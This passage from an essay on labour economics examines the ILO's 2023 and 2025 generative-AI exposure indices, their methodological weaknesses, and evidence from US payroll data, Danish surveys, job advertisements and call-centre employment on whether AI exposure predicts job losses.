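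The ILO's main finding also depends partly on how high GPT-4's scores were. A model that gave higher scores could move jobs from augmentation potential to automation potential, which would change the ratio between the two.

Another weakness of the ILO's prompt is that it didn't specify whether automation "with GPT technology" included software that nobody had built yet. Eloundou's rubric avoids this problem. GPT-4's single score for each task therefore depends on an unstated assumption about such software. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the American scores under a different assumption, but nobody can do the same with the ILO's results.

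### The ILO's 2025 redesign

The revised index addresses some of these objections. Gmyrek and colleagues started from Poland's national classification of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks, and generated initial scores with three language models. They then surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, who gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task.

A smaller group of Polish and international experts reviewed a sample of the tasks over several rounds of discussion. Where the workers and experts differed, the researchers used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to reconcile the scores. They then built an AI system that used the results to predict scores for the other Polish tasks and for those in ISCO-08. They checked its predictions on tasks they had held back.

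The 2025 redesign improves on asking GPT-4 alone. Mouchel and colleagues cite the 2025 index as an example of scoring by a single proprietary model without outside evidence, but that criticism fits the ILO's 2023 study much better. The redesign also lowered clerical scores, a change that other evidence supports. In the November study by Mouchel and colleagues, office and administrative work was among the groups whose scores fell furthest below the 2023 American scores.

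The human ratings also have limits. Workers rated tasks from their broad occupational group, which for professionals includes both accountants and nurses, so they did not necessarily know the work they were judging. Even workers who know a job well may not know what AI can do. The ILO's researchers chose Poland partly because its income lies between those of the richest countries and the emerging economies. They argue that they were measuring what is technically possible, which should not depend on the country. But a Polish office worker probably pictures a task being done with a computer and digital records, and the same task may be quite different where records are on paper.

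Language models were also used at nearly every stage. People rated less than a tenth of the Polish tasks, and the scores for ISCO-08 are predictions. Two models helped to settle disagreements between the human raters, although the original doubt was about models. The check on held-out tasks compared the predictions with the study's own adjusted scores, so it can show that the system reproduces those scores, but not that they are right.

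Gmyrek and colleagues defend the use of models partly by citing Eloundou's study, which they say shows "close alignment" between GPT-4 and human experts. According to Henseke and colleagues, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 66% of work activities.

### Are the estimates an upper bound?

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond described their 2023 estimates as an upper bound, because they assumed that everyone who could use generative AI would do so. Actual use is lower. Anthropic compared Eloundou's scores with records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. In theory, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, but people used Claude for a much smaller share. Bick and colleagues found that fewer than half of workers use generative AI even in most of the occupations and tasks where it has spread.

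However, later AI may be able to do more than the AI of 2023, so an upper bound for 2023 would not apply to it. The ILO's figures may not have been an upper bound even for 2023, since another model might have given higher scores. People may also use AI for tasks with low scores. Mouchel and colleagues examined 1,288 tasks for which Anthropic's data showed significant use of Claude, and the version of their index adjusted to match that use still rated 304 of them as unexposed. People often use AI for part of a task, or where it saves them less than half the time.

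The models improved considerably between 2023 and 2025, but the ILO's average score fell by 0.01 because lower scores for clerical work offset higher ones for specialised digital work. On one reading, the revised scores are more realistic, and the stable average suggests that the 2023 estimate was about right overall.

A sceptic would say that the average cannot show this, because the ILO's method and the technology changed at the same time. If workers and experts give the same task lower scores than GPT-4 does, the change of method could hide a large increase in what AI can do. Yin and her co-authors, quoted by Northwestern University, warn that even rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias.

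The British study supports the sceptic on this point. Average scores from three successive versions of Google's model fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then to 0.29, while those from OpenAI's models rose and then fell back. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models, gave the lowest scores of all nine. More capable models therefore do not automatically give higher scores, and a flat average is poor evidence that exposure has stopped growing.

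The 2025 scores look more dated now that AI agents can browse the web and carry out several steps of work in ordinary office software. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote Eloundou's rubric for such systems because some tasks that once needed specially built software no longer do. In 2023, GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1, the label for tasks where AI works without extra software. In the November study by Mouchel and colleagues, six of the seven models with access to evidence put a larger share there.

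The ILO's two sets of exposure scores are 21 months apart and come from different methods, so the change between them cannot show how much AI improved. To measure how much exposure has grown, the ILO would need to apply one method to the AI of two different years.

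## Does exposure predict what happens to jobs?

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would show only that AI could do a task. For anyone to lose a job as a result, a firm must adopt the technology, find it profitable, and need less labour for each unit it produces. Demand must also not grow enough to use the spare labour, and the firm must have no other tasks for its workers. The process can stop at any of these steps, and the ILO's scores cover none of them.

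### From a task to a lost job

Firms don't adopt a tool just because it works, but this objection is weaker for office work in rich countries than it was in 2023. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. About 40% of those whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, compared with 93% of those whose employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training. Adoption is harder in places like Latin America, where many of the workers who could benefit from generative AI don't use a computer.

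The technology also has to be worth the money. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a March 2026 essay by the economist Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If it is the only task in a job still done by a person, automating it saves the firm the whole wage. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ someone to do them. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs made up of only a few tasks, whatever the average exposure score.

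Even a useful tool may save less labour than exposure scores imply. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in experiments at real workplaces. Gains were generally even smaller in studies of changes that researchers had not arranged. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so their results probably overstate how much AI helps with a whole job.

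Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. This was true of 17% of users where employers promoted the technology, compared with 8% where they didn't. But employers who find other work for existing staff may still choose not to replace them when they leave.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for both kinds of adjustment in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to score the tasks in each advertisement. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline in average exposure came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs. Another 39.5% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest came from the two acting together. The ILO gives each occupation one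 score, so its index would miss changes within jobs until someone rescored the tasks. Advertisements show what employers ask for rather than what workers do, and the timing alone cannot prove that AI caused the change.

### What happens when demand grows

When a firm needs less labour per unit, the effect on employment depends on how much more its customers buy. Imas and Shukla give the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten each. The firm needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it may need more than ten if the lower price attracts enough new customers.

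Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Suppose a service needs 20% less labour per unit after firms adopt AI, and its price also falls by 20%. With a constant elasticity ε, sales are 0.8^(−ε) times their old level. Each sale needs 0.8 times as much labour, so employment is 0.8^(1−ε) times its old level.

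| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment | Change in employment if the price falls only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | −11% |
| 2 | +56% | +25% | −1% |

The last column matters because wages are only part of most firms' costs, and firms may keep some of the savings as profit. If the price falls by only half as much as the labour needed per unit, even a demand elasticity of 2 is not quite enough to preserve the jobs. The usual rule that employment grows when the elasticity is above 1 depends on customers receiving the full saving.

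The same calculation applies whether AI automates a job or augments it, so an occupation with "augmentation potential" could lose a tenth of its workers while those who remained had a better tool and perhaps higher pay.

Imas and Shukla use a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb to show how large the effect could be. In this model a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the whole output. If a worker divides the day equally between four tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and the model assumes that quality rises in proportion. Output rises even if the machine does its task only half as well as the worker did. If it does the task equally well, output rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.4 times its old level. This is augmentation in its most favourable form, yet the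 firm could now produce its old output with fewer than half the workers.

Jobs with low exposure scores can also be at risk. Long-haul truck drivers score low on most indices, but driving is nearly their whole job, and Imas and Shukla think that, because of self-driving trucks, they are at greater risk than management consultants. A job can even disappear without a machine doing any of its tasks. Typewriter mechanics, for example, lost their work when offices replaced typewriters with computers.

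### The ILO's warning about exposure scores

The typewriter example comes from the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief published in February by the same five researchers who wrote the 2025 review, three of them from the ILO. They state that exposure indicators reveal "technological susceptibility, not labour market outcomes" and should not be used to forecast job losses. Their reasons also apply to the ILO's own index. Exposure scores are based on the assumption that today's tasks will stay the same, and they leave out wages, the cost of adoption and any growth in demand. They also leave out competition from people who have lost other kinds of jobs. For example, an accountant who moves into auditing makes it harder for auditors to find work.

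The researchers also compared how several exposure indices correlate with pay. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 index, which relied on experts' views of automation before generative AI, to 0.54 for an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who also built the index behind the IMF's 40% figure. The correlation was 0.42 for Eloundou's scores and 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 scores. The ILO's figure is probably lower because its most exposed group, clerical workers, is not especially well paid.

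A government that relied on Frey and Osborne would help mainly low-paid workers, while one that relied on Felten would focus on higher-paid ones. The correlations cannot show which government would be right, because that depends on what later happens to the workers.

Some researchers have checked exposure scores against outcomes. As *AI Exposure Scores* reports, Frank and others found that no single index predicted unemployment risk well, although a combination of five explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. Dominski and Lee had more success with an index they updated as AI improved. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, employment fell 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points more in occupations that scored 10 points higher. This association is useful for prediction, but other changes in the same occupations could also produce it.

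### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence that exposure matters comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and ranked their occupations by Eloundou's exposure scores. In the August 2026 version, they find no widespread job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

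Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. A count of layoffs would not show this change. Neither would a national total, because workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

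Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and adjusted for other possible explanations.

| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15 points | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | 5.3 |
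| All three | −8 points | 5.7 |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education makes the most difference. With all three, the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, it would hurt new graduates in particular, and adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They also report that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

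One of their findings supports the ILO's distinction between automation and augmentation. They used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly get Claude to do a task for them from those where people work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations with more automation. Employment was flat or rising where people worked with Claude, especially for experienced workers. But the occupations the ILO labelled as augmented are not necessarily the ones where people work with AI like this.

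### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that AI can help with are often jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between Eloundou's AI exposure scores and a measure of exposure to remote work. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. Remote work alone could reduce junior hiring, because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them.

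To compare the two explanations, they used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they examined AI and remote work separately, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

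Henseke and colleagues found something similar in British job advertisements, using exposure scores from nine language models. Before they controlled for remote work, higher exposure was associated with fewer advertisements after 2022 for all nine models. After they controlled for it, the association was positive and significant for seven of the nine, but the combined estimate was close to zero.

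The American payroll results are harder to explain this way, because the gap only fell from 18 points to 15 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Lambert and Schindler measured the proportion of juniors among new hires, while the payroll study counted how many young people had jobs, with data running until mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

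Timing doesn't settle whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a reply to Lambert and Schindler, points out that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The reply suggests that the two explanations, remote work and AI, may be connected, because remote work turned junior office jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could later do. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper using US government data, finds a sudden drop in early-career hiring in exposed industries when ChatGPT appeared, but also some changes in trend around the start of the pandemic. Such an immediate drop is a little suspicious, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

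### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

A more direct test is to find out which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official Danish records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not. They found no average effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

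Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But firms that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their hiring of young people any more than other firms did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots were replacing young workers. Lambert and Schindler ran a comparable test for remote work and found that firms that had offered it in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

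The Danish result is the strongest evidence against early job losses, but the study ends before AI agents could carry out long pieces of office work, and the American gap has widened since then. The study also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss any effect that reached both. For example, a company might stop recruiting juniors because it expects to automate their work later, or lose business because its customers now ask a chatbot instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar objections to studies of this kind.

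In August 2026 the ILO reported that young people were finding it harder to enter work. That fits the pattern in the payroll data, but remote work or a general slowdown in hiring could also explain it.

### Call centres

Call centres offer a test of the ILO's 2023 warning that AI might close off office work as a route to better jobs in poorer countries. They are highly exposed to AI, they employ many people in countries like India and the Philippines, and companies have had several years to try chatbots.

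The global figures support the warning. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's quarterly data, which start in 2009, employment fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters and never before that. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres grew at about the same pace as other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, which makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause.

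The Philippines seems to contradict this. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that the country's contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4% to 1.68 million. The number comes from the industry, which has an interest in looking healthy, and it covers 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest global fall in its most recent quarter.

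Both sets of figures could be right. The world may need fewer call-centre workers while a larger share of them are in the Philippines. Because clients can move their contracts between countries, demand for one country's services can respond strongly to price and quality even if total demand hardly changes. AI may also make these moves easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that when language becomes easier to trade between countries, so does labour. This kind of growth can last only while there is work left to take from elsewhere, and proposed American restrictions on offshoring could end it sooner.

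Punongbayan also warns that an industry can grow while AI eliminates some of its jobs, and that it might have grown faster without AI. Philippine outsourcing firms have cut their target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best, although he thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious. He cites an ILO review from June 2026, which concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited, though the organisation of work had changed. The ILO's July report on the ASEAN countries of South-East Asia, which include the Philippines, also found little sign of mass layoffs.

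But in 2023 the ILO was concerned about where these jobs lead as well as how many there are. Revelio Labs followed people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Of those who changed occupation, only 10.8% reached better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.
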